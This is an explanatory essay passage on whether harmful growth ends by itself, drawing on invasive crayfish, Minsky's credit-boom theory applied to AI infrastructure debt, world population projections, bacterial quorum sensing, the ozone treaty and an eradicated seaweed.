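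The crayfish have since declined in about half of the Wisconsin lakes where biologists monitor them. Szydlowski, Elgin and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term macrophyte and snail community responses to population declines*, examined ten lakes in 1987, 2002, 2011 and 2020. Crayfish had declined in four of them. For comparison, three others had many crayfish for most of that time and three had few. Earlier work had found little harm to plants and snails when traps caught fewer than five male crayfish each, a rare measurement of something like a harm threshold.

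In two of the four lakes, crayfish were scarce in 1987, abundant in 2002 and 2011, and scarce again by 2020. Water plants there were as plentiful and diverse in 2020 as in the lakes with few crayfish. Snails had recovered only partly. The researchers suggest that snails recover later because they need the plants for food and shelter. In the other two lakes, crayfish were already abundant when the study began and declined from then on. Yet the plants there had recovered less by 2020, perhaps because the crayfish had done damage for longer.

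Recovery may look slightly better than it was, because snails also declined in the lakes with few crayfish, which served as the baseline. The sample was also small, with only two lakes of each kind. Even so, the plants declined when crayfish increased and came back when crayfish declined, which would be hard to explain by chance.

The crayfish may have caused their own decline by destroying the water plants that hide them from fish, which leaves them exposed where there are few rocks to hide under. If so, this limit took effect only after they had removed much of the vegetation. Disease and a warming climate are also possible causes. Larson (2026), in *Is the rusty crayfish (Faxonius rusticus) a transient invader?*, reported in May that the harm is still fading as the crayfish become fewer and smaller, but that the causes remain poorly known. He also warned that other invading crayfish might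 replace them, as quagga mussels replaced zebra mussels.

University of Illinois Extension's *Reign of invasive rusty crayfish may be ending; Wisconsin lakes rejoice* presents the recovery as evidence that some invaders die off naturally and that native species then rebound with little management. That fairly describes these lakes after the decline, but it is less useful as advice for a lake that crayfish have just entered, where plants and snails might face decades of damage first.

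### Recoveries and lasting losses

Other invasions have also ended well. Szydlowski and colleagues cite a California stream where native algae-eating animals recovered within a ten-year study as the New Zealand mudsnail declined. At European sites invaded by giant hogweed, the number of native plant species recovered about three decades after the hogweed began to decline. According to Haubrock and colleagues, the green seaweed *Caulerpa cylindracea* ranked as the most harmful invader in the Mediterranean until native grazers began to eat it, and it soon collapsed in most areas. The grazers adapted much faster than the estimate of 200 generations would suggest.

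Elsewhere, native animals have not recovered after an invader declined. At an Australian site, researchers found no recovery in the 27 months after cane toads declined. The toads are poisonous, and large predators were still scarce after deaths from eating them. Twenty-seven months may have been too short for a recovery. Flood and colleagues mention a longer case in Lake Gatun in Panama, where native fishes had not recovered after 45 years even though the invasive peacock bass had become fairly scarce.

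Whether a species has become rare or has disappeared matters more than any of these timescales. Snails can recolonise a bay from elsewhere in the lake, but a bird that lived only on one island can't return after the last one dies, however few snakes are left.

These cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because researchers choose them for their unusual histories or good records. *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined 775 studies of invasions on land, most of them about plants. Invasive plants reduced native plant diversity, and the loss was greater where the invader had been present longer. Effects on soil chemistry and physical properties tended to be weaker in older invasions. Comparing invasions of different ages can't show how any one of them developed, and some invaders in the sample may have declined. But if invaders generally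 became harmless with age, older invasions should have shown smaller losses of native plant diversity.

A review that Szydlowski and colleagues cite found that ecosystems often recovered within a decade after people removed an invader. This is good evidence that the damage can be reversible. But these cases differ from those in which an invader runs out of victims, because people choose when to end the damage, often before the invader has exhausted its prey or habitat.

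At Sparkling Lake, also in northern Wisconsin, biologists began intensively trapping rusty crayfish in 2001, and fisheries managers limited catches of the game fish that eat them. *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* reports that rusty crayfish catches fell by more than 95 percent over eight years, while native crayfish and sunfish gradually recovered. Rusty crayfish numbers have stayed low for nearly 15 years since the trapping stopped. Sparkling Lake covers only 64 hectares, and the same effort might not be affordable in a much larger lake.

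## Credit booms that end in a crash

Credit booms usually end when the prices of houses, land or shares stop rising, because by then many borrowers can pay their debts only if prices keep going up. This usually happens before lenders run out of people to lend to. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), the American economist Hyman Minsky argued that a long period of calm is enough to make an economy's borrowers this dependent on rising prices.

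### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorted borrowers by how they can meet their payments. Suppose a company owes $100 million at 5 percent interest and must repay $10 million of the loan this year, so it needs $15 million in all.

If the company earns $16 million, it can pay everything out of income, which Minsky called *hedge finance* (the term is unrelated to hedge funds). If it earns $8 million, it can pay the interest but not the full repayment, so it needs a new loan to replace part of the old one, which is *speculative finance*. If it earns $3 million, it can't even pay the interest, so it must sell something or go deeper into debt. Minsky called this *Ponzi finance*, after Charles Ponzi, who in 1920 paid early investors with later investors' money. Minsky's term also covers honest borrowers, such as a developer whose new tower has no tenants yet.

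Now suppose the company has to refinance all its debt at 9 percent. If it earns $8 million, it can no longer cover its interest and has slipped from speculative to Ponzi finance. If it earns $16 million, it falls short of the $19 million it now owes and has slipped from hedge to speculative finance. In both cases its sales and costs are the same as before. Minsky thought a central bank could set off a crash in this way by raising interest rates to fight inflation. Borrowers short of cash would have to sell assets, whose prices would probably collapse.

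An economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers copes well with a bad year, because lower profits don't force anyone to sell. Minsky's central claim is that prosperity gradually replaces hedge finance with the other two kinds. He called this a theorem, though the 1992 paper states it in words without proving it.

The reasoning behind it is plausible. In good years few borrowers default, so loans look safe, and a bank that keeps its old margin of safety loses business to banks that lower theirs. AIER, an American economic research institute, describes this as optimism that grows the longer the market does well. Banks also earn money by inventing new kinds of loans, which is why Minsky called bankers "merchants of debt".

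The borrowing even produces some of the profits that seem to justify it. When a firm borrows to build a factory, the money becomes income for builders and machine makers, who use it to repay their own loans. In Minsky's simplified account, the total profits of all businesses equal total investment plus the government's deficit. As long as investment keeps up, the lending therefore helps keep defaults rare, which reassures lenders. When investment slows, profits fall in many firms at once.

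### How prices and borrowing feed each other

*Collateral* is property that a lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay. *Leverage* is the value of what a borrower owns divided by the borrower's stake in it, which is that value minus the debt. A property company with buildings worth $100 million and a debt of $80 million has a stake of $20 million, so its leverage is 5. In this example, the lender will lend up to 80 percent of the buildings' value, and the company always borrows as much as it can.

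| Step | Buildings | Debt | Own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Prices rise by 10 percent | 110 | 80 | 30 |
| The company borrows 40 and buys more | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Prices fall by 10 percent | 135 | 120 | 15 |
| The company sells 60 and repays debt | 75 | 60 | 15 |

*Millions of dollars, for an invented company.*

After the rise and the fall, each building is worth only 1 percent less than at the start, but the company has lost a quarter of its stake. An owner with $20 million of buildings and no debt would have lost $200,000. The company also has to sell $60 million of buildings although its tenants are still paying their rent. If the lender becomes nervous and lowers the limit from 80 to 75 percent, the company has to sell $75 million of buildings instead.

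In general, a company with leverage L that wants to keep it constant must sell (L − 1) percent of its holdings for every 1 percent that prices fall. One company's sales hardly affect the market, but many companies may be in the same position. Suppose that when they sell 1 percent of their combined holdings, prices fall by 0.2 percent. With leverage at 5, an initial fall of 1 percent makes them sell 4 percent, which lowers prices by another 0.8 percent, and the next round of sales takes off another 0.64 percent. The rounds add up to 5 percent. If k is the effect of sales on prices, here 0.2, the initial fall grows by a factor of

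1 / (1 − k(L − 1))

| Loan as a share of value (%) | Leverage | Total fall after an initial fall of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.25 percent |
| 67 | 3 | 1.7 percent |
| 75 | 4 | 2.5 percent |
| 80 | 5 | 5 percent |
| 83 | 6 | No limit |

*An invented market with k at 0.2. The formula is accurate only for small changes.*

The product k(L − 1) works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is below 1, each round of sales is smaller than the last and the fall dies out. If it is 1 or above, the fall continues until the companies have nothing left to sell or someone with their own cash starts buying.

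The same arithmetic applies when prices rise and borrowers buy more as a result. During those years, a lender who raises the loan limit from 67 to 80 percent of an asset's value sees mainly higher profits, although the change triples the effect of the next small fall in prices.

This can happen even when the collateral isn't risky. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* quotes the central bank's warning about "a feedback loop of further forced selling" among hedge funds that borrow to buy British government bonds.

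### Costs that borrowers don't count

A company that sells in a hurry also lowers the value of other people's property. Imagine a hundred companies with $100 million of buildings each. One of them sells half of its buildings, which is 0.5 percent of the total, and prices fall by 0.1 percent. The seller loses about $50,000 on the buildings it keeps, and the other 99 companies lose $9.9 million between them. Some of those companies may then exceed their own loan limits and have to sell too. When the first company decided during the boom how much to borrow, it had no reason to consider the other companies' losses.

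This looks like an externality, but it isn't necessarily inefficient, because whoever buys the cheap buildings gains what the owners lose. In a 2008 model by the economist Guido Lorenzoni, firms have to sell when they most need cash, and they can't make up the shortage by borrowing against their future earnings, so the buyers' gain is worth less than the sellers' loss. Each firm borrows a sensible amount given what others do, yet everyone could be better off if all of them borrowed somewhat less. The same obstacles to borrowing also keep some good projects from getting a loan at all, so Lorenzoni did not conclude that credit is generally too plentiful.

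Eduardo Dávila and Anton Korinek refined the argument in 2018 by separating two effects of a fall in prices. The fall tightens the loan limits of everyone who has pledged similar collateral, which generally means people borrowed too much beforehand. It also moves wealth from sellers to buyers, which can mean people borrowed either too much or too little. A wave of forced sales therefore doesn't prove that there was too much debt.

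These models are mostly about people who own or trade the assets. The damage spreads further when banks lose so much on property loans that they stop lending to others, such as a bakery that had no part in the boom but wants a loan for a new oven. The bakery can't count on the boom ending before it suffers, because the same losses that end the property lending also cut off its loan.

### What happened after past credit booms

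A rich country has a financial crisis only once every few decades, so one country's history is too short to test Minsky's idea. Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, collected records of bank lending in 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and tested whether lending growth over the previous five years helped predict a crisis. The chance of a crisis starting in any given year was just under 4 percent, but it was 2.8 percentage points higher after five years in which lending had grown about 7 points a year faster than average. Other economic data added very little to the prediction.

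The predictions were still rough. Given a randomly chosen crisis year and ordinary year, the model rated the crisis year as riskier about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. When each forecast for the years after 1983 used only earlier data, the figure was 65 percent.

In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) used data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016 and found a stronger signal when debt and asset prices rise together. They classed a country as overheated if its three-year growth in business debt was in the top fifth of all cases and its rise in share prices was in the top third. The chance of a crisis within the next three years was then 45 percent, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. When household debt and house prices had surged instead, the chance was 37 percent. The United States met the household test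 from 2002 to 2006, just before its own crisis. The results hold without the data from 2008 onwards.

More than half of the overheated economies went three years without a crisis, so a credit boom often slows or continues without a crash. About a third of crises also came without either warning in the preceding three years. Greenwood and colleagues still favour early action, such as making banks hold more capital. They calculate that doing nothing makes sense only if a false alarm is extremely costly compared with a crisis that nobody tried to prevent.

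The damage from a bust depends heavily on debt. In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) studied 17 countries from 1870 to 2013. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted house or share prices rose well above trend and then fell by more than 15 percent within three years. They compared recessions that followed a bubble with recessions that did not.

| Bubble before the recession | Shortfall, 1870–2013 | Shortfall, 1948–2013 |
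|---|---|---|
| Shares, slow credit growth | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Shares, fast credit growth | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Houses, slow credit growth | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Houses, fast credit growth | 8.5 | 7.5 |

*How far output per person was below its level after a recession without a bubble, five years after the economy peaked, in percentage points. The estimates allow for other economic conditions and exclude the years around the World Wars.*

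Housing bubbles with fast credit growth did by far the most damage. In the long sample, output per person typically grew 7 percent in the five years after an ordinary peak, and these bubbles wiped out more than that gain. After the Second World War, the shortfalls that followed share bubbles were too small to distinguish from chance. Financial crises accompanied 7 of the 37 post-war recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone, compared with 11 of the 18 that followed bubbles in both shares and houses.

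Schularick and Taylor found that five years after a post-war crisis began, output was still about 8 percent below its earlier trend and investment about a quarter below. The losses were no smaller than before the war, although governments now insure bank deposits and central banks lend freely in a panic. One possible reason is that banks had grown much larger relative to the economy, perhaps partly because they expected a rescue. The comparison with the earlier trend may exaggerate the losses, since a boom can push output above a sustainable level.

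Those averages leave out the crisis of 2008. According to official figures, US output fell by about 4 percent between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009. The unemployment rate rose from 5 to 10 percent. Employers cut nearly 9 million jobs, and employment did not return to its earlier level until 2014. Many of those who lost their jobs had never taken out or sold a risky mortgage.

### Busts that leave something useful

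Some economists see a bust as part of how an economy adopts new technology. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the first half of the twentieth century that innovation comes in waves, and that the downturn after each wave closes firms that can no longer compete and frees their workers and equipment for better uses. In 2002 Carlota Perez applied a similar idea to railways, electricity and computers. In her account, investors at first build far more than they can profitably use. After the crash, others use the infrastructure, now cheap, in a longer, steadier period of growth.

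The telecoms bust of 2001 is a good example. American companies had borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay much more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed. When the money ran out, WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies went bankrupt, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their jobs. But the cable stayed in the ground, and new owners bought it cheaply. The price of sending data fell, and the internet companies of the next decade used the spare capacity. The recession of 2001 was mild, and without the bubble the cable might have taken much longer to build.

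The figures from Jordà and colleagues support this view for postwar share bubbles, especially those without a credit boom, but not for housing booms financed by debt. One difference is who bears the losses. Shareholders who lose money can't be forced to sell. The telecoms companies had large debts, and much of the loss fell on bondholders, but the banking system survived. In 2008 many of the losses fell on banks and funds that relied on short-term loans and had to sell when their lenders withdrew.

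A bust is also an unreliable way to remove bad investments. Forced sales hit whoever has debts to repay, including well-run firms, and a bank short of capital may refuse good projects along with bad ones. Investment after post-war crises seems to have fallen too far for the cuts to have removed only waste. Even Schumpeter thought a deep depression could destroy sound businesses, and Perez thought the good years after a crash depended on governments changing the rules of finance. Even when the infrastructure proves useful, the people who benefit from it ten years later may not be the ones who lost their jobs or savings.

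### The AI investment boom

*Hyperscalers*, the companies that own the largest data centres, paid for the early part of the AI boom mainly out of their own profits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over the following five years. The Bank expected the industry to fund roughly half of that from its own cash and the rest from outside sources, mostly debt.

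The Bank of England estimated that about $450 billion of AI debt had been issued in 2026 by the start of October (Dina, *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 2026). It expects hyperscalers alone to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Together, hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-centre operators are borrowing more than the British government.

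Bonds are only part of what the hyperscalers may have to pay. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives a total of slightly more than $4 trillion, which also includes leases, promises to buy equipment or services, guarantees and backup loans. The total measures commitments, not expected losses. But a company with a long lease on a data centre owes the rent whether or not customers come, so the lease can strain its cash much as debt does.

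In Minsky's terms, a hyperscaler that can pay its debts from an established advertising or cloud business is still a hedge borrower. A data-centre company is closer to speculative or Ponzi finance if it must refinance in three years and its only large customer is an AI developer that loses money. An AI developer that covers its losses by selling new shares is in a different position, because its shareholders can't demand repayment even if they lose everything.

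The industry's profits also depend partly on its own investment, as in Minsky's account of a boom. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's own chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion without any new demand from the public. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

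Investors in AI shares are counting on large future profits. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* found that a typical AI share cost 31 times its expected profits for the coming year, compared with 19 times for a wider index. A high price can be reasonable if profits grow fast enough, and AI systems have been improving quickly. But a technology can succeed while most of the companies that paid for it lose money, as happened with fibre-optic cable.

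### Central banks' warnings and reassurances

Officials became more worried about the AI boom during 2026. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (a bank that serves central banks), judged in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", but that the boom could last only if AI firms met high expectations for their earnings. By June, Wu reports in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (2026), the same institution was warning that much of the money came through loosely regulated private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

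In November Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, named AI as one of the two risks that had grown most in a year. Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar*, says his concern has moved beyond expensive technology shares to record borrowing, opaque financing and competition with governments for capital. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports similar concern at the US Federal Reserve, where some policymakers also raised the possibility of a half-point interest rate increase in December. Minsky expected higher rates during an investment boom to turn speculative borrowers into Ponzi borrowers.

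The Bank of England's November report also contains some reassurance. Investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings, and markets had been volatile, but trouble in one market had spread little to others and the British financial system had held up. This was only a mild test, because no large AI borrower has defaulted yet. However, central banks have a duty to point out risks, and many of the risks they describe never lead to a crisis.

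Past crises are a mixed guide to the AI boom. So far it looks more like a boom in shares and business debt than one in housing, and in the post-war data from Jordà and colleagues, share bubbles did little lasting damage even when credit grew fast. But they count only bank loans as credit, which would miss most of the bonds and private credit that finance AI. Greenwood and colleagues include bonds, and their 45 percent chance of a crisis applies when business debt and share prices both surge.

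AI borrowing alone is probably too small to meet their test for the United States. A country enters the top fifth when its business debt grows by about 9 percent of GDP in three years, or roughly $2.7 trillion for the US. If AI companies borrow about $600 billion a year, they would add $1.8 trillion in three years, even if all of them are American and repay nothing. But other businesses borrow too, and the Bank of England expects AI companies to need still more money in 2027. A national average may also hide lenders who have put much of their money into one industry.

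### Who would bear a bust

Shareholders would lose first, including people who own shares in AI companies through a pension fund and may not know it. Bondholders and investors in private credit funds would lose next. Ordinary banks' losses would depend on how much they had lent to data-centre companies and to the funds that finance them, which is hard for outsiders to judge when the financing is opaque.

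Builders, electricians and equipment suppliers would lose work if AI investment stopped suddenly, even if no bank failed. AI investment accounted for a substantial share of economic growth in January, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, so a sudden stop would slow the economy directly. Governments might also have less room to help than in 2008. The Bank of England says public debt is rising relative to GDP around the world, which limits what governments can spend in the next crisis.

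The Bank of England thinks AI companies may be borrowing enough to push up interest rates worldwide, which would make loans more expensive for governments, households and other businesses. The Bank doesn't say by how much, and energy prices have also raised rates this year. The extra cost would shrink if the AI boom ended in a bust, so a family looking for a mortgage might gain if its members kept their jobs.

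### What would happen to AI itself

Most existing AI systems would survive even a severe bust. A trained model is a set of computer files, and running it takes chips, electricity and staff but doesn't require repaying the investors who funded its training. If the owner of a data centre went bankrupt, its creditors would probably sell the chips or rent them out cheaply. Researchers would still know how to build the models. A bust would therefore differ from the starvation that shrank the reindeer herd on St. Matthew Island, because AI companies could lose most of their market value without their models becoming less capable.

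A bust would do more to slow new development. Companies could postpone their largest data centres and training runs, and if AI investment stayed low for five years, as investment in general has after post-war crises, the delay could be considerable. Chips also age much faster than fibre-optic cable, so a crash might leave behind little of use except buildings and power connections. But companies with large profits from other businesses could keep spending and buy weaker competitors. A government that considered AI important to national security could pay for research itself. Progress from better methods needs less money than progress from larger data centres, and cheap second-hand chips would help anyone working on such methods.

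The protection a bust gives depends on when it comes. Investors stop lending when they doubt they will be repaid, which may happen long before or long after AI becomes able to do catastrophic harm. An early bust could give people several more years to prepare. If the bust came late, the dangerous systems would already exist, and their owners might be short of money for security and safety work.

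## Cases where growth slowed before doing serious harm

Growth sometimes slows well before it causes the feared disaster. The best-known example is the human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population was about 8.3 billion when that date passed.

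### An equation that reaches infinity

In the logistic equation, each additional member slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, thought that people might be different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population could do more to protect itself and improve its living conditions, so it would grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate per head rise with the population:

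dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but this equation does so on a definite date. Writing t₀ for that date and C for a constant, the solution is

N = C / (t₀ − t)^k

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) fitted the curve N = C/(t₀ − t)^k to 24 estimates of world population, N, from the time of Christ to 1958. The population on this curve becomes infinite at the date t₀. The best fit put t₀ at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years, with C at 179 billion and k at 0.99. Because k is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before t₀ halves.

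In 1994 there were 32.87 years left, and dividing 179 billion by 32.87 to the power 0.99 (about 31.7) gives 5.6 billion. The real population was slightly larger, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. On 1 July 2026 there were 0.37 years left, and the same calculation gives about 480 billion. The UN projection for that day was 8.30 billion, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

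The population growth rate began to fall long before 1994. It peaked at 2.3 percent a year in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, and is now about 0.8 percent. But the predicted rate for 1963 was only 1.6 percent, and the faster growth of those years kept the total population on schedule for another three decades. Until the 1990s, someone who checked only the total would have thought the prediction was coming true.

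The equation failed because greater wealth stopped producing more people. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes this as the cancellation of a loop in which people improved technology and better technology supported more people. He suggests that AI might restart the loop, because money could then buy more researchers.

### Smaller families

In the usual sequence, which demographers call the *demographic transition*, death rates fall first as food, sanitation and medicine improve. Birth rates stay high for some time, so the population grows quickly until they fall too. Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* explains that this rapid growth is temporary because it depends on the gap between birth and death rates.

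Women worldwide had five children on average in 1965, according to Our World in Data's *Population momentum* (2019). UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024. Life expectancy rose to 73.3 years by 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995, which would be very hard to explain if hunger had been slowing population growth. A famine did slow growth briefly around 1960, when tens of millions of people died in China. Births there then rebounded, which is one reason the global growth rate peaked in 1963.

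Parents had fewer children as more of them survived, more girls stayed in school, and contraception became easier to get. In cities, children also cost more to raise and earned less for the family. Not everyone had a free choice. India sterilised millions of men in 1976, many of them under pressure, and China enforced its one-child policy with fines and forced abortions. Fear of a population explosion helped governments justify both campaigns. But fertility also fell below replacement in Brazil, which never ran such a campaign.

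Von Foerster and colleagues called for people to control population size by having just over two children per family. They expected setting up a mechanism for this to be "extraordinarily difficult". The global fertility rate has come close to that number without such a mechanism, so nothing keeps it there. More than half of all countries are already below 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run.

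UN DESA expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. It gives an 80 percent chance of a peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak much sooner, at 9 billion in 2056. *新研究* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News), reports their estimate that world fertility may have fallen below replacement this year for the first time in history.

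Even so, falling birth rates slow population growth only gradually. Past growth has left the world with many young adults, who will have many children in total even if each couple has only two. UN DESA expects this effect to add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, 79 percent of the growth it projects. If its projection is right, the population will peak about 120 years after the growth rate peaked in 1963, at more than three times its 1963 size. Harvests have so far grown faster than the population, so the delay has not caused the mass starvation that many people predicted in the 1960s.

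### The cost to other species and the climate

An ecologist could object that this growth, though it slowed before doing serious harm to people, had already done serious harm to the rest of nature. Farmers cleared forests and drained wetlands to feed billions more people, and many species declined or disappeared. Since 1960 the population has grown about 2.7-fold, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have roughly quadrupled, and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air has risen by about a third.

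The objection is largely right. Couples decided how many children to have mainly for the sake of their own families, so deforestation and a warming climate had little influence on their decisions. Smaller families did reduce the damage, because a population that followed the 1960 curve would have cleared far more forest and burned far more fuel. But emissions per person rose by about half over the same period, which slower population growth does nothing to limit. The demographic transition is good evidence that a spreading process can slow down without a disaster for its own members, but it gives little reason to expect that bystanders will be safe.

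### Bacteria that respond to crowding

Some organisms respond to crowding before it harms them. *Burkholderia glumae*, a bacterium that causes a disease of rice, releases ammonia when it feeds on amino acids. In laboratory broth, the ammonia can make its surroundings alkaline enough to kill it. *Bacterial quorum sensing, cooperativity, and anticipation of stationary-phase stress* (Goo, Majerczyk and colleagues, 2012) found that *B. glumae* and two related species prevent this by preparing for crowded conditions.

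They do it by *quorum sensing*, in which bacteria respond to the concentration of a chemical they all release. *Control of bacterial metabolism by quorum sensing* (Goo, An and colleagues, 2015) describes the steps. Each cell makes a small molecule called C8-HSL, which diffuses into the broth and builds up as the cells multiply. Above a certain concentration, enough of it diffuses back into the cells to bind to a receptor protein. The receptor and the molecule together switch on a gene called *qsmR*, whose protein switches on the genes for making oxalate. The cells release the oxalate, which neutralises the broth.

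The signal depends on how many cells there are, not on how much ammonia they have released, so the response can begin while the broth is still harmless. *Bacterial quorum sensing and metabolic slowing in a cooperative population* (An, Goo and colleagues, 2014) compared normal cells with two mutants, one unable to make the signal and one without a working *qsmR*. The team measured 75 substances involved in basic metabolism at 6 and 10 hours after moving the cells to fresh broth, early and midway through the response. Between those times, the total amount of these substances per cell rose by 15 percent in normal cells, 68 percent in the mutant without the signal and 39 percent in the mutant without a working *qsmR*.

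*Membrane Depolarization and Apoptosis-Like Cell Death in an Alkaline Environment* (Nam, Goo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the vast majority of mutant cells, which could not make the signal, were dead after 24 hours. The mutants survived if the researchers added either the signal or a chemical buffer that kept the broth at pH 7. Normal cells died in much the same way as the mutants when the researchers moved them to liquid at pH 9. Normal cells survive in broth because they stop it from becoming too alkaline. *Lethal Consequences of Overcoming Metabolic Restrictions Imposed on a Cooperative Bacterial Population* (Goo, Kang and colleagues, 2017) reports that their broth turns slightly alkaline at first and then becomes more acidic again.

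An and colleagues call quorum sensing a "metabolic brake" because it also makes crowded cells take up less glucose. But the oxalate may matter more for survival. It deals with the waste without slowing growth, and a buffer that did the same was enough to save cells without the brake.

The arrangement is also vulnerable to mutants that ignore the signal, which grow faster at first and outcompete normal cells when the two share a flask. The same problem may have kept restraint from evolving in the soil bacteria that die in their own acid. *Burkholderia thailandensis*, one of the related species, has a partial defence. Majerczyk, Schneider and Greenberg (2016), in *Quorum sensing control of Type VI secretion factors*, found that quorum sensing also switches on toxins that cells deliver to their neighbours by contact, and that these toxins hold back the mutants in mixed colonies.

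Such defences can fail. Goo and colleagues reported in 2017 that when they disabled another part of *B. glumae*'s metabolism, mutants with a broken *qsmR* appeared and spread. *Disappearance of Quorum Sensing in Burkholderia glumae During Experimental Evolution* describes laboratory strains that lost quorum sensing, and with it their protective oxalate, after repeated transfers to fresh broth.

The quorum sensing that saves *B. glumae* also controls the toxin the bacteria use to attack rice grains, so it helps them damage their host.

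### The ozone layer

Bystanders are more likely to escape harm when people limit growth on purpose. Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1960s and early 1970s, CFC production grew by about 10 percent a year, doubling about every seven years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

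The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. World production fell, then rose again as other uses grew, and by 1987 it was back to about its 1974 level. If it had grown 10 percent a year over that period, it would have more than tripled. Countries adopted these early bans before anyone had observed any damage, and the bans gave the world much more time to respond.

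Pressure for further action on CFCs weakened in the early 1980s. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2 to 4 percent. Then, in May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that about a third of the ozone over their station was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". It forms because chlorine reacts much faster on the icy clouds of the polar winter, and the models of the time left out these reactions.

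Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop production almost entirely by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010, along with money to help them switch.

Controls on CFCs took effect slowly because the chemicals stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the late 1990s and has fallen gradually since. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In a simulation by NASA scientists without any controls, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

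The treaty came too late to prevent all harm. The ozone hole still opens every spring, and the extra ultraviolet radiation has caused some skin cancers. But the damage is a small fraction of what continued growth would have caused, and most of the ozone is coming back.

Several things made agreement easier. Only a few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began supporting international controls in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. Voters in the countries that made most of the CFCs were also at risk of skin cancer. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

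### A seaweed in California

People have sometimes stopped an invader before it could spread, but they did not stop the tropical seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia*. In 1984 a diver saw about a square metre of it growing beneath the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco. It was a hardy strain that aquariums kept for decoration. By 1989 it covered about a hectare, ten thousand times as much, so it had doubled roughly every four and a half months. The museum denied responsibility, scientists argued about how harmful the seaweed was, and nobody removed it while it was small. By 2000 patches were scattered over more than 100 square kilometres of seabed.

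In 1998 more than a hundred American scientists asked the US government to keep the seaweed strain out of the country, and in 1999 the government banned imports of it. In June 2000 divers surveying eelgrass found it in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, near San Diego. Treatment began 17 days later. Crews covered each patch with a tarpaulin and pumped chlorine underneath, which killed everything there. Divers found the last living pieces in 2002, and officials declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006, after spending about $7 million.

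The same strain had therefore arrived in two places, with very different results. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a lagoon is easier to search than an open coast. The seaweed has also declined along much of the French coast since 2000, for unclear reasons, so the damage to the Mediterranean may not be permanent. But Californians could not have known in 2000 that this decline would happen, and acting early cost them little compared with what they might have lost.

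### When a limit comes in time

These cases are well-known successes, picked to illustrate how a limit can come in time. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often that happens, but they do suggest some conditions that help.

| Case | Early warning? | Response in time? | Who bore the harm? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human population | Not needed, since couples had other reasons | For people, but not for many species | Parents paid for children, others for much of the rest | Extinctions are not |
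| *Burkholderia* | Yes, from crowding | Yes, within about 10 hours | The bacteria themselves | Not once the cells are dead |
| CFCs | Yes, in 1974 | Partly, as the hole opened first | Everyone, including voters in producing countries | Mostly, over decades |
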